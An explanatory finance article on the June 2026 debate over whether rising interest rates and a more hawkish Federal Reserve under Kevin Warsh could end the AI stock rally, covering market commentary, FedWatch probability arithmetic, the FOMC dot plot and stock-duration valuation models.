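# Rising interest rates and the Federal Reserve as a threat to the AI stock rally in June 2026

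## What was the warning about interest rates and AI stocks in June 2026?

In June 2026 several market commentators warned that rising interest rates could end the rally in AI stocks, meaning the shares of companies that build AI systems or supply the chips and data centres behind them. The best-known warning is an opinion column by Jamie McGeever of Reuters, *The AI rally may have finally met its match*, published on Monday 8 June. Technology shares had had their worst session in more than a year the previous Friday. The column argued that stock market rallies rarely end just because they have lasted a long time. Something usually has to trigger the end, and for the AI boom it "may well be rising interest rates" (McGeever, 2026, reprinted in the Jakarta Post as *The AI rally may have finally met its match in the Fed*).

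McGeever adapted the idea from the economist Rudi Dornbusch, who blamed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for ending long-running economic expansions. In McGeever's version, the Fed mainly harms the stock market.

### The Fed, bond yields and the AI rally

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, tries to keep inflation low and employment high, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. About eight times a year, its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) votes on a target range for the federal funds rate, or policy rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Fed raises this rate to slow borrowing and spending when prices are climbing too fast, and cuts it when the economy needs help. In June 2026 the range was 3.50% to 3.75%. The committee left it there on 17 June, after its first meeting under a new chair, Kevin Warsh, as Foster reported in *What Did Kevin Warsh’s Fed Debut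 Reveal?* (2026).

Treasury yields are a separate matter, because the Fed does not set them. A Treasury yield is the annual return on US government debt of a given maturity, and it changes all day as investors buy and sell. The ten-year yield reached 4.53% on 5 June, according to Ma (2026), in *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath as fears of Fed rate hikes*. That was 78 basis points above the top of the Fed's range, a basis point being one hundredth of a percentage point. (A typical Fed move is a quarter of a point, or 25 basis points.)

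The two kinds of rate are linked through expectations. Investors won't want to lend to the government for two years at 3.7% if they think the policy rate is about to go well above that. So yields can jump even when the Fed holds the policy rate steady, as it did on 17 June. The two-year yield rose by about 15 basis points that day because Warsh had hinted at keeping rates high for longer, as Liverance (2026) described in *Kevin Warsh Comments Send Shiver Down Investors’ Spines*. The cost of money that McGeever writes about includes both yields and the expected policy rate.

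US shares started 2026 poorly and hit a low at the end of March, then rebounded in April and May. Morningstar's *After the Latest AI Stock Rally, Investors Face a Reality Check* attributes the change to a shift in investors' focus. In the first quarter they worried about the businesses that AI might wreck, especially software companies. In the second they invested in the AI infrastructure buildout. The hyperscalers, the largest data centre operators (here Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet), provide much of the money for that infrastructure, and a good part of it goes to chip companies.

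The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, or SOX, is the usual gauge of chip shares. Invesco's *Is the angst over AI spending and Fed inaction warranted?* defines it as an index of leading companies that design, make and sell semiconductors and related equipment. The SOX had nearly doubled in 2026 before it dropped 10% on 5 June. It was therefore still up roughly 70% to 80% for the year, and McGeever thought these gains were in danger.

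### McGeever's argument

McGeever's column starts with the news of 5 June, when the government reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, double what forecasters expected. Shares fell, even though more jobs normally mean more spending and, in time, more profit. McGeever argues that investors took the report as a sign of higher interest rates at a moment when the market was "priced for perfection", meaning that shares were worth their price only if nearly everything went right. At such prices, a small rise in interest rates can cause losses that it wouldn't cause if shares were cheaper.

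McGeever cites signs of excess to show that prices had reached this point, including the growth in forecasts of capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres. Analysts at Goldman Sachs had just raised their estimate for the four hyperscalers over 2025–2030 by 18%, from $4.5 trillion before the first-quarter earnings season to $5.3 trillion. This leads McGeever to ask what return the spending will ever earn. But the higher forecast also makes chip companies' near-term profits look safer, because they receive the hyperscalers' spending as revenue.

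Another sign is the number of large companies about to go public. Investors expected the listings of SpaceX (the rocket company, which also develops AI), Anthropic and OpenAI to value the three at just under $4 trillion together. McGeever compares this with their revenues. SpaceX had sales of less than $20 billion in 2025, OpenAI was taking in barely more than $20 billion a year, and Anthropic took in less than $5 billion in its first quarter. Multiplying Anthropic's quarter by four brings the combined total to about $60 billion a year at most, so the expected valuation is roughly 65 times sales. That ratio is startling, but past sales make fast-growing companies look especially expensive, and McGeever grants that the revenues "will undoubtedly grow".

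Shares of Marvell Technology, a chipmaker worth about $100 billion, rose 33% in a single day after Jensen Huang, chief executive of the much larger chipmaker Nvidia, said that Marvell would soon be a trillion-dollar company. McGeever treats the jump as buying driven by fear of missing out, with almost no connection to Marvell's business.

The most systematic warning came from the bank Citi, whose strategists keep a "bear market checklist" of 18 warning signs. (A bear market is a long, deep fall in share prices, by convention 20% or more.) The signs include earnings forecasts, flows of money into funds, valuations, capital spending, investor sentiment and the issue of new shares. In early June the strategists counted 10 of the 18 signs worldwide and 11.5 in the United States, the most worrying reading since the financial crisis of 2008. They said the count was still below its levels before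 the bear markets of 2000 and 2008, but its direction worried them because it has tended to climb faster after reaching double digits.

These four pieces of evidence overlap. Citi's list includes capital spending and new share issues, so the Goldman forecast and the three big listings partly repeat it. None of the items McGeever cites is an interest rate. They make a fair case that AI shares were fragile in June 2026, but a fragile market could fall for many reasons.

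McGeever connects this fragility to the Fed in a short passage near the end of the column. Bond yields were rising, and traders had almost fully priced in a quarter-point increase in the policy rate by December. Before the war with Iran, which drove up oil prices, they had expected nearly three cuts. If each cut is worth a quarter of a point, expectations had moved by almost a full percentage point in a few months. McGeever adds that the labour market was getting stronger, inflation was high and financial conditions were still loose, meaning that money remained easy to raise. All of this gives the Fed reasons to tighten. If borrowing costs do rise, McGeever concludes, history suggests that both economic growth and "the runaway stock market" are at risk.

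The warning is more hedged than the headline, with McGeever writing that rising rates "may well" be the catalyst. McGeever says bubbles usually burst when several indicators become extreme together, rather than from one trigger, and that the cost of money is one of the triggers that "pack more of a punch than others". McGeever does not say when the rally will end or what level of interest rates would end it. The claim is hard to refute because a rally that survived one rate rise would not contradict it, and a crash with some other main cause could still be made to fit.

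McGeever names the jobs report as the trigger of the sell-off, but the selling began a day earlier. Ma recounts that the chip designer Broadcom gave disappointing guidance late on Wednesday 3 June, chip shares fell on Thursday, and the jobs report made things worse on Friday. McGeever's column does not mention Broadcom.

### Who else made the argument, and who rejected it

Others had given similar warnings before McGeever. In November 2025, the investor Ruchir Sharma said that a Fed decision to raise rates was the one common factor in the bursting of earlier bubbles, as quoted in Business Today's *The most hated bubble in history* (2025). On 2 June, three days before the sell-off, Duprey (2026), in *Only One Man Can Kill the AI Boom*, named Warsh as a bigger threat to AI shares than any competitor. Duprey argued that a record $22.8 trillion of money in the US economy had let investors justify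 paying 35 to 50 times annual earnings for AI growth stocks, and that a single rate decision could reprice them all.

Michael Hartnett, the chief investment strategist at Bank of America, was also pessimistic, mainly because of the bond market. On the morning of 5 June, before the jobs figures were out, his team warned that bonds end booms and bubbles. According to Newsquawk's *BofA weekly flow data shows USD 39bln into bonds*, the team thought that a gain of more than 125,000 jobs, with unemployment at 4.2% or lower, could push the thirty-year Treasury yield up towards 5.25%. Ten days later Hartnett gave a longer list of things that end booms, which 董 reported in *空头”美银Hartnett“更悲观”了* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Hartnett said booms end when the bond market makes capital extremely expensive, when the leading shares fall sharply, or when voters use elections to demand more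 jobs or lower inflation.

Unlike McGeever, Hartnett named a date. He told investors to keep taking profits until the FOMC meeting of 29 July, when he expected Warsh to start leaning towards higher rates. He based this partly on history. Over the past hundred years, once annual inflation had passed 4%, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by an average of 4% in the next three months and 7% in six. Inflation in May 2026 was 4.2%. His bank's sell signal, which had been active for four weeks, has a weaker record. After the 17 earlier signals since 2002, global shares lost 2% to 3% on average over the following two or three months, and the signal was right about 60% of the time. Losses of that size make for a bad quarter but are far smaller than those at the end of a bubble. Hartnett's case for calling it a bubble rested more on concentration. 赵, in *空头”美银Hartnett：美股牛市的命运取决于“中选和伊朗*, reported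 his estimate that AI shares made up 39% of the S&P 500, a share he compared to that of the railways in the 1880s.

Warren Pies, co-founder of the research firm 3Fourteen, used nearly the same proverb as McGeever but was calmer about the market. He said on CNBC after Warsh's press conference that bull markets are "usually murdered by the central bank", but Liverance reports that he did not think this was happening yet. Pies expected the profits of S&P 500 companies to grow by more than 20% in 2026. The only year he could find in which profits had grown that much without a double-digit return on shares was 2018, when the Fed was tightening. On this view, good earnings protect the market until the Fed actually begins to raise rates, even if investors fear a rise. But one year is weak evidence for a rule, and shares had already fallen sharply on 5 June while the Fed left rates unchanged. Brian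 McCarthy, a guest on Schwab Network's *AI Boom v. Fed Tightening* (2026) on 25 June, was more worried than Pies. He thought that 75 basis points of increases could start a spiral of weaker earnings and more expensive credit, and he wanted the Fed to step back and let the AI investment cycle play out.

*'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses a 3 June blog post by Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, who argued that a surge in expected profits is the clearest sign of a bubble. Since 1985 analysts have predicted average annual earnings growth of about 13% for S&P 500 companies, but the companies have delivered about 7%. When profits are good, investors are tempted to project them forward, and the following years then disappoint. Lamont therefore sees the expected growth that Pies thinks protects the rally as a sign of a bubble.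 If Lamont is right, the boom could end without any action by the Fed, because profits fell short of what investors had paid for.

Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley shifted the emphasis of his warnings from interest rates to liquidity, the cash that the Fed supplies to financial markets. On 18 May, his team warned that shares would have their first meaningful correction since March if long-term rates kept rising, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. By 22 June, he thought the Fed's support was fading and ranked liquidity above rate rises as the main near-term risk, according to investingLive's *Liquidity squeeze not rate hikes is the near term threat to stocks* (2026).

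The economist George Lagarias doubted that the Fed's interest rate or its holdings mattered so much. In *Did the Fed drive the tech selloff?*, he pointed out on 24 June that shares had risen 63% since 2022 even though the Fed had shrunk its holdings of bonds and other assets by a third. Companies also carried little debt, about 14% to 16% of their total capital at market value. Lagarias accepted that a tougher Fed could cause a correction in AI shares but did not see how that would lead to a bear market. His point about shares rising answers Wilson better than McGeever, since it concerns the Fed's holdings and not its interest rate. The debt ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it falls when share prices soar even if companies repay nothing, so it partly reflects the valuations in dispute.

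UBS's investment office disagreed that the Fed was about to raise rates. In *Markets should overcome near-term headwinds*, published on 11 June, its strategists said they would expect an increase only if US growth picked up to more than 2.5%, unemployment fell steadily, or inflation expectations rose and stayed up. They expected none of these soon, and forecast that the Fed's next move would be a cut, in March 2027. They attributed the fall in technology shares to investors adjusting their positions, and pointed to strong demand for AI computing. May sales had risen 30% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, and the big cloud companies had announced advance orders for computing worth $2 trillion.

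## Why did investors expect the Fed to raise rates?

Before the war with Iran, investors had expected nearly three rate cuts, as McGeever noted, but by early June they expected a rise. Fundstrat's *The Warsh of Wall Street* (2026) describes a similar swing in futures prices, from two or three cuts in 2026 to one or two rises. Expectations shifted with the news about inflation and jobs, while the Fed had kept its target range unchanged since December 2025.

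### Oil, tariffs and the May jobs report

The war nearly stopped shipments of crude oil through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $70 a barrel before the war. On 5 June it cost $93.09, about a third more, as Troise and Veiga reported in *Markets have worst day since October* (2026). More expensive fuel raised the cost of shipped goods, and US tariffs had been pushing prices up since before the war.

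The Fed targets 2% inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. (The 4.2% for May in Hartnett's warning comes from the consumer price index, or CPI.) PCE inflation was 3.8% in April, and the Fed's staff estimated that it reached 4.1% in May, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for June. Petrol was only part of the problem, because core PCE inflation, which leaves out energy and many foods, was 3.3% in April and an estimated 3.4% in May. The staff blamed the core figure on tariffs, energy costs feeding into other prices, and demand from the AI buildout. They expected total inflation to slow in the second half of the year but core inflation to change little.

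Expensive oil alone is not a good reason to raise interest rates. Higher rates cannot reopen a shipping lane, and they take months to affect spending, by which time the oil price may have fallen again. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *What happened at Kevin Warsh's first Fed meeting as chair* (2026) makes this point and forecasts that the Fed will leave rates unchanged for the rest of the year. Core CPI had risen only 0.2% between April and May, an annual rate of about 2.4%.

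The argument for raising rates anyway was that inflation had been above 2% for more than five years. Most officials at the June meeting said people might get used to it, and companies and workers might start setting prices and wages accordingly. There was little sign of this so far. Most measures of longer-term inflation expectations were still consistent with 2%, and hourly pay had risen 3.4% in the year to May, half a point less than in the year before.

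Inflation had also made the policy rate less of a burden on borrowers. With the rate at about 3.6% and prices rising 4.1% a year, the overnight rate after inflation was about minus 0.5%. The Fed was arguably loosening policy by leaving the rate unchanged while inflation climbed. This calculation overstates the loosening, because borrowers care about inflation over the life of a loan, and Fed officials expected only 2.3% in 2027. Using that forecast, the inflation-adjusted rate was still above 1%. Several officials did not think the policy rate was holding the economy back, while a few thought it was doing so slightly. Warsh called the effect "uneven" at his press conference. He saw some restraint in housing but said he would have a hard time using that word about financial markets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026).

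The jobs report of 5 June then showed that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total nonfarm payroll employment increased by 172,000 in May 2026* (2026). Economists had forecast 85,000. The government also raised its earlier estimates, from 115,000 to 179,000 for April and from 185,000 to 214,000 for March, according to Fox Business' *US economy added 172,000 jobs in May, beating expectations* (2026). The revisions added 93,000 jobs to the 87,000 by which May beat the forecast, so the total surprise was about 180,000 jobs, roughly twice the surprise in the headline figure.

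The report contained little direct evidence of inflation. Unemployment stayed at 4.3%, and many Fed officials said later that month that the labour market was not pushing prices up. The report mattered because it removed the main reason to cut rates. When inflation is high and unemployment is rising, a central bank has to choose which to address. With unemployment steady, the Fed could focus on prices. Some officials had worried earlier in the year that the labour market was weakening, but the recent figures eased those concerns.

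Bond prices suggest investors took the report this way. For weeks, Treasury yields had risen and fallen with the price of oil, as Towfighi noted in *Nasdaq, S&P 500 suffer worst day of year as AI stocks tumble*. On 5 June, yields rose even though oil fell. The two-year yield, which closely follows expectations of Fed policy, went from 4.04% just before the report to 4.16%.

Some investors were already leaning towards expecting a rate rise before the jobs report. MetaTrader's *Nasdaq Futures Plunge as Broadcom Sinks on Disappointing AI Chip Sales Forecast*, published the day before the report, noted that Lorie Logan, a voting member of the committee, had said higher rates might be necessary later in the year. By then FedWatch showed about a 50% chance of a rise by December.

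### How futures prices become probabilities

Most press reports about the chance of a Fed decision rely on FedWatch, a tool from the exchange operator CME. It is based on federal funds futures, contracts that traders use to bet on the average policy rate in a given month. Each contract is priced at 100 minus the rate traders expect, according to CME Group's *Introduction to CME Fed Watch*.

If the policy rate is 3.63%, about where it was in June 2026, and nobody expects a change, the contract for a month after the next meeting should cost 96.37. If it costs 96.20 instead, traders expect a rate of 3.80%, 17 basis points higher. The Fed normally moves in steps of 25 basis points, so 3.80% must be an average of two possible outcomes, no change and a one-step increase. Dividing 17 by 25 gives a 68% chance of the increase and leaves 32% for no change.

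In CME Group's method, the calculation for several meetings is a tree with two branches at each meeting. *The CME FedWatch Tool Aggregated Enhancement Explained* gives an example with a 50% chance of a rise in June and a 50% chance of a rise in July. Multiplying along the branches gives a 25% chance of no rise by the end of July, a 50% chance of exactly one and a 25% chance of two. The average outcome is a rise of 25 basis points.

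Three journalists could correctly describe those same prices in different ways. One could write that the chance of a quarter-point rise was 50%, and another that the chance of a rise of at least a quarter point was 75%. A third could write that the market had "fully priced in" a quarter-point rise, because the average was 25 basis points.

Something like this seems to have happened on 5 June, when reports of the odds for December ranged from 43% to 98%. Towfighi reported the low figure for CNN, up from 26% a month earlier. Briefing.com's *Semiconductor weakness and rising yields weigh on market* (2026) gave about 71% shortly before midday, and a Reuters story in the Miami Herald gave 68.4%. All of these figures came from FedWatch.

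The odds moved during the day. Just after 9 a.m. in New York, the Thai news service RYT9 (2026) reported a 57.7% chance of at least one rise, a 41.6% chance of no change and a 0.7% chance of a cut. But timing does not explain CNN's 43%. Towfighi's story includes closing prices, and Troise and Veiga, who also wrote after the close, reported a better than 60% chance of a rise by the end of the year. Towfighi doesn't specify which outcomes the 43% covers, but it is almost certainly the chance of exactly one quarter-point rise, excluding two or more.

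The arithmetic supports this. If the chance of exactly one quarter-point rise was 43% and the chance of at least one was about 70%, the chance of two or more was about 27%. Counting two or more as two, the average expected rise was 0.43 × 25 plus 0.27 × 50, or about 24 basis points, which is 97% of a quarter point. Miami Herald's *Wall St slides as chip stocks fall* (2026), another Reuters story from the same day, reported that money market prices implied a 98% chance of a rise, and Oxford Economics told Fortune (2026) that traders had fully priced one in. These figures probably describe nearly the same prices, although they look contradictory.

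McGeever's statement that traders had almost fully priced in a rise by December is therefore accurate as a description of their average expectation. According to the FedWatch figures, traders still saw about a 30% chance that the Fed would not raise rates at all in 2026, balanced by a similar chance that it would raise them more than once.

Other measures from that day were lower. On Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on whether events will happen, the chance of a rise in 2026 was 52% (Chetia, *Odds of a Fed Hike This Year Jump on Prediction Markets*, 2026). The data company LSEG estimated a 65% chance for December, up from 48% before the jobs report (Chavez-Dreyfuss, 2026). The level depended on the method, but in both the FedWatch and LSEG figures, the report added between 16 and 21 percentage points.

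On 10 June the government reported that CPI inflation had risen from 3.8% to 4.2%, and markets were still fully pricing in a rate rise by the end of the year, according to interactive investor's *Tech stocks spooked by US inflation at 3-year high* (2026). Then the United States and Iran announced a preliminary agreement, and oil fell to its lowest price since March. When the FOMC met on 16 June, the manager of the Fed's market operations told members that investors were not pricing in a rise until the middle of 2027. The expected date had slipped by about half a year in less than a week, probably mainly because oil prices fell.

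### Warsh's first meeting as chair

On 17 June the committee voted 12–0 to keep the policy rate at 3.50% to 3.75%. This was its first unanimous decision in a year, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Fed Holds Rates Under New Chair; Projections Turn More Hawkish*. Investors had expected no change, so they paid more attention to what was new in the documents.

The Federal Reserve's statement of 17 June 2026 was much shorter than earlier ones. It describes the economy in a few sentences, attributes part of the inflation to supply shocks, and ends with "The Committee will deliver price stability." It contains nothing about future decisions. Earlier statements had an easing bias, wording that suggested the next move would be a cut, and most officials wanted to drop it. Warsh went further and told reporters that he couldn't give any forward guidance, or hints about what the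 Fed will do next. He thinks markets work better when investors react to economic data than when they try to guess how the Fed will react.

Investors still got a hint from the dot plot. Four times a year, the 19 officials who take part in FOMC meetings (only 12 of them vote) can each submit a projection of the right policy rate at the end of the coming years. In March, none of them projected a rate above the current range for the end of 2026, but in June nine did. Three projected one quarter-point rise, five projected two and one projected three, according to fedagenda (2026), in *Weekly Update*. Eight projected no change and one projected a cut. The 19th official, Warsh, has long disliked the exercise and submitted no projection.

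The median of the 18 projections was 3.8%, up from 3.4% in March. With an even number of projections, the median is the average of the middle two, which were 3.625%, the middle of the current range, and 3.875%, one step higher. Their average is 3.75%, which the Fed rounded to 3.8%. Cooper (2026), in *Fed Review-Jun 2026*, calls this a "half-hike", and no official had projected it. Some readers nevertheless took the median to mean that the Fed was projecting a rise. Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor* (2026), for example, translates it as "1 hike".

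The published median reflected an evenly split committee, because Warsh, the chair, declined to break the tie by submitting a dot. With 19 dots, the median is the tenth from the bottom. If Warsh had projected no change or a cut, the median would have been 3.6%, and the press would have reported that the Fed was on hold. If he had projected a rise, it would have been 3.9%.

Officials also raised their projections of inflation. The table below gives the medians.

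| Median projection | Made in March | Made in June |
|---|---|---|
| PCE inflation, 2026 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Core PCE inflation, 2026 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Core PCE inflation, 2027 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Economic growth, 2026 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Policy rate, end of 2026 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Policy rate, end of 2027 | 3.1% | 3.6% |

One would expect an oil shock to bring higher inflation and slightly lower growth. The higher forecast for core inflation in 2027 is more worrying, because it means officials no longer expected all of the extra inflation to fade when oil prices fell. Still, the median projection for the policy rate at the end of 2027 was back inside the current range. Even the typical official who moved towards a rise does not seem to have expected a long series of them.

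Warsh played down the dots. He joked that his colleagues had used pencils with big erasers to fill them in, and said he "didn't hear tons of conviction". He also pointed out that each dot marks the outcome an official thinks most likely, which may still have less than a 50% chance of happening. An official who sees a 40% chance of one rise, 35% of no change and 25% of a cut would submit a dot for a rise while thinking that a rise probably won't happen.

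The minutes, which the Fed published three weeks later, show that only a few officials saw a case for raising rates in June, and even they all backed the decision to wait. Most officials described two scenarios. If inflation soon began to fall back to 2%, almost all of them thought it would be right to hold rates or eventually cut them. If inflation stayed high because of AI demand, the war or tariffs, while the labour market held up, almost all of them thought some increase would likely be needed. Officials disagreed mostly about which scenario would happen.

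Traders reacted as though the Fed had become much tougher. Cooper reports that they now fully priced in a rate rise by October instead of early 2027, and that the highest policy rate implied by futures rose by 19 basis points that day, to 4.13%. Analysts had unanimously expected the new median dot for 2026 to be 3.625%, implying no change in the policy rate, so even half a rise was a surprise. Fundstrat, however, thought the Fed had only moved its projections to where the market already was.

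### Why most economists still expected no rise

Professional forecasters mostly disagreed with the futures market. Before each meeting, the New York Fed asks banks and investment firms what they expect. In its *Survey of Market Expectations* (2026), which 61 firms answered between 3 and 8 June, the median forecast was no change until at least March 2027 and then one cut by the end of June 2027. On average, the firms gave a 43% chance that the rate would be in its current range at the end of 2026, 30% that it would be higher and 26% that it would be lower.

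Economists at other firms gave similar answers. Of the 102 that Reuters polled between 4 and 9 June, 72 expected no change in rates for the rest of the year (Reuters, *Fed to hold rates this year, cut calls fade*, 2026). After the June meeting, Goldman Sachs expected no cut in 2026, while Citi still expected three, starting in September (The Express Tribune, *US Fed holds interest rate steady*, 2026). Citi's strategists were counting bear market signs, but if its economists were right, falling rates would have helped shares. UBS expected a cut in March 2027.

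Around 5 June, futures implied about a 70% chance that rates would be higher by December, while firms in the New York Fed's survey put the chance at 30%. Timing may explain part of the gap, since some firms probably replied before the jobs report came out. The gap remains when averages are compared. The survey's probability-weighted average rate was only about two basis points above the current rate, while the average implied by futures was about 24 above it. This rules out a common reason for surveys and futures to differ, which is that the most likely outcome in a survey is compared with an average from futures.

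Another part of the gap is probably a term premium. For bonds, this is the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, because they risk being stuck with a low return if rates go up. Something similar happens with futures. A bank that would lose money if the Fed raised rates may want protection even if it thinks a rise is unlikely, and will accept a slightly bad price for it, much as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. If many traders do this, the rate implied by futures ends up higher than the rate they expect. FedWatch doesn't adjust for this, so it counts the premium as part of the probability of a rise.

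The manager of the Fed's market operations warned the committee in June that term premiums had likely raised the market's implied path for interest rates. The minutes give no estimate of how much. If the premium had been 8 of the 24 basis points on 5 June, for instance, the expected rise would have been 16 basis points, or about two thirds of a quarter-point step. Most of the increase in the odds of a rate rise on 5 June is harder to attribute to a premium, because a premium that built up over months would also have been there the day before.

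The premium also affects the longer Treasury yields in McGeever's argument. The manager noted that governments and central banks, which tend to buy US debt whatever its price, now own a smaller share of it, while private investors, who care more about the price, own a larger share. This shift could push up the ten-year yield even if expectations about the Fed stayed the same.

A few well-informed people expected a rise. In Duke University's *Fed Survey Report* (2026), dated 15 June, 17 participants projected that the rate would end 2026 above its current range, and ten of them projected two quarter-point rises. One participant thought tighter policy would be needed "before long" to keep expectations of higher inflation from becoming entrenched.

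The economists who expected no change had been moving toward the market's view for months. In Reuters' early June poll, about 70% of economists expected the Fed to hold rates all year, up from just under half in May and about a third before that. By late June the share was over three quarters, and nearly 40% of respondents had raised their rate forecasts again, according to Reuters' *Fed to hold rates this year, economists say, defying market bets* (2026). Josh Hirt of Vanguard, who had earlier expected a cut, said that if the data continued in the same direction it would be "extremely difficult to justify not moving rates higher".

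## Why would higher interest rates lower the price of AI stocks?

If the Fed raises rates as traders expect, even a quarter-point rise could hurt AI stocks, though McGeever concedes that it "doesn't sound like much". The usual explanation is that a share is worth the future profits it will bring its owner. When interest rates rise, money that arrives later is worth less today, and investors expect many AI companies to earn most of their profits a long time from now.

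### Present value and duration

An investor who can earn 8% a year elsewhere won't pay a full dollar for a dollar that arrives next year. The most it makes sense to pay is about 93 cents, because 93 cents invested at 8% grows to a dollar. For a payment C that arrives in N years, the present value P is

P = C/(1 + r)^N

where r is the discount rate, the annual return investors require. It consists of the yield on safe government debt plus a risk premium, the extra return investors want for bearing risk. Anyone can look up the yield, but nobody can observe the premium directly. With the ten-year yield at about 4.5%, as on 5 June, a premium of 3.5 points gives a discount rate of 8%, and the examples below start from there.

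If the discount rate rises from 8% to 9%, the present value of a dollar due in five years falls from 68.1 cents to 65.0 cents, or about 4.5%. The present value of a dollar due in 20 years falls from 21.5 cents to 17.8 cents, or about 17%. The loss is larger because the higher rate applies for 20 years instead of five.

Duration is the approximate percentage fall in an asset's price when its discount rate rises by one percentage point. For a single payment, it is close to the number of years until the payment arrives. In an appendix to *The Duration of Value and Growth* (Inker, 2021), John Pease recounts that Frederick Macaulay coined the term in the late 1930s for the average wait for a bond's payments, weighted by their value. About a year later, the economist John Hicks independently derived a measure of how sensitive any stream of payments is to the discount rate, which gives nearly the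 same number.

A share has no final payment date. In the simplest textbook model, which OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)* sets out, a share is worth the present value of all its future dividends. Call next year's dividend D and suppose that dividends then grow at a rate g for ever. The value is D/(1 + r), plus D(1 + g)/(1 + r)^2, and so on. Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). If g is smaller than r, the terms shrink and the infinite sum has a simple total:

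P = D/(r − g)

The price depends on the gap between the discount rate, r, and the growth rate, g. If r rises slightly and g stays the same, the price falls by a fraction roughly equal to the rise divided by the gap. The duration is therefore 1/(r − g).

Two hypothetical shares will each pay a $1 dividend next year. One has dividends that grow 3% a year and the other 6%. At a discount rate of 8%, the gaps between the discount rate and dividend growth are five and two percentage points, so the prices are $20 and $50 and the durations are 20 and 50. If the discount rate rises to 8.5%, the slower-growing share falls to $18.18, a loss of 9%, and the faster-growing one falls to $40, a loss of 20%. At 8%, dividends more than 20 years away make up 39% of the slower-growing share's value and 69% of the faster-growing one's.

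In the formula, lowering the growth rate has the same effect on the price as raising the discount rate by the same amount. If r stays at 8% but investors cut their growth forecast for the second share from 6% to 5.5%, its price also falls from $50 to $40. Nobody can tell from the price alone whether investors changed their minds about interest rates or about AI.

### Why the formula exaggerates for fast-growing companies

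AI companies have been growing much faster than 6% a year. But with growth of 20% and a discount rate of 8%, the formula gives a negative price. It fails because it assumes the growth lasts forever, and no company can grow that fast forever.

Aswath Damodaran, in the textbook chapter *Closure in Valuation*, explains that a company cannot permanently outgrow the economy, because high profits attract competitors and the company's size eventually makes further growth harder. His rule of thumb is that the permanent growth rate should not exceed the safe interest rate. If that rate is 4.5% and the discount rate is 8%, the discount rate exceeds the growth rate by at least 3.5 points. The duration, once growth has settled down, is then at most about 29, so the share with a duration of 50 breaks his rule.

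A more realistic model has two stages of growth. Suppose one company's dividends grow 20% a year for ten years and 3% a year after that, while a second company pays the same dividend today but grows it 3% a year throughout. At a discount rate of 8%, the first company's shares are worth almost four times as much as the second's. If the rate rises to 8.5%, the first company's shares lose 10.7% of their value and the second's lose 9.1%. The decade of fast growth makes the shares only a little more sensitive to interest rates because it raises the value of both early and late dividends. Dividends after the tenth year make up 76% of the first company's value and 62% of the second's.

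Advisor Perspectives' *Aha! Interest Rates Do Matter* (2022) suggests a common shortcut for estimating duration, which is to use the price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by annual profit per share). By that measure, the AI shares that Duprey described, at 35 to 50 times earnings, would have durations of 35 to 50. Pease puts the duration of the whole stock market between its price-earnings ratio and its price-dividend ratio, but warns that these estimates become questionable when growth comes mostly early or mostly late. In the two-stage example, the share costs 65 times next year's dividend, but its duration is only about 24.

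A longer wait for dividends does lengthen a stock's duration. If a company reinvests all its earnings for ten years and then pays dividends that grow 3% a year, a half-point rise in rates lowers its share price by 13.2%. Its duration is about 29, compared with 20 for a company that starts paying dividends next year.

Ben Inker, who heads asset allocation at the investment firm GMO, has another objection to the claim that growth stocks are "long-duration". Investors who buy growth stocks as a group regularly lose money on the ones that disappoint. Between 1983 and 2020, the companies in the expensive half of the S&P 500 grew 7.9% a year after inflation, but turnover in the group cost investors 5.8% a year, mostly because growth stocks fell as they turned into ordinary ones. If lower interest rates made growth stocks much more expensive relative to the rest of the market, investors would lose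 more on each disappointment. Inker thinks this limits how far the relative price of growth stocks moves when rates change, so he concludes that their durations are only slightly longer than the market's.

GMO favoured cheap stocks over growth stocks at the time, so the conclusion suited it. The argument is also about where prices should settle over years, so it is little help to someone who owns a handful of AI shares on the day yields jump. But it does show a weakness in the slogan, which rests on the assumption that all of today's fast growers will earn the distant profits reflected in their share prices.

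### Temporary and lasting rate rises

The constant-growth formula uses one discount rate, r, for every future year. Raising r therefore means raising it forever, but a Fed rate increase may last only a year or two.

A temporary rise can be modeled by giving each year its own discount rate. A profit due in year ten is then divided by ten factors, one for each year. If the Fed's policy rate is 0.25 points higher for only two years, two of those factors rise from 1.08 to 1.0825 and the other eight stay the same. The present value falls by a little under 0.5%. A profit due in year 40 loses the same percentage, because only two of its 40 factors change.

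Nagel and Xu (2024), in *Movements in Yields, not the Equity Premium*, use a general version of this calculation. They add up the changes in the interest rate for each future year, giving slightly less weight to later years because shareholders will have received some dividends by then. With these weights, a quarter-point increase lasting two years also lowers stock prices by about 0.5%. In their main calculation, they assume that Fed announcements do not change interest rates more than seven years ahead, since yields react mostly at shorter maturities.

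The table shows how the values of five assets change when the discount rate rises from 8% to 8.5%. The data centre in the first row earns the same amount every year for five years and is then worthless.

| Asset | Loss if the rise is permanent | Loss if it ends after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre with a five-year life | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Share with 3% growth for ever | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Share with 20% growth for ten years, then 3% | 10.7% | 0.9% |
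| Share that pays nothing for ten years, then grows 3% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Share with 6% growth for ever | 20.0% | 0.9% |

A stock's duration matters a great deal if the rise in rates is permanent, but hardly at all if it is temporary. If investors expect the Fed to raise rates and reverse course two years later, that expectation gives them no reason to sell AI shares rather than supermarket shares. The median Fed projections of June 2026 showed roughly this path. The Fed would have to raise its rate by almost six percentage points for two years to reduce the value of distant profits by 10% through that rise alone.

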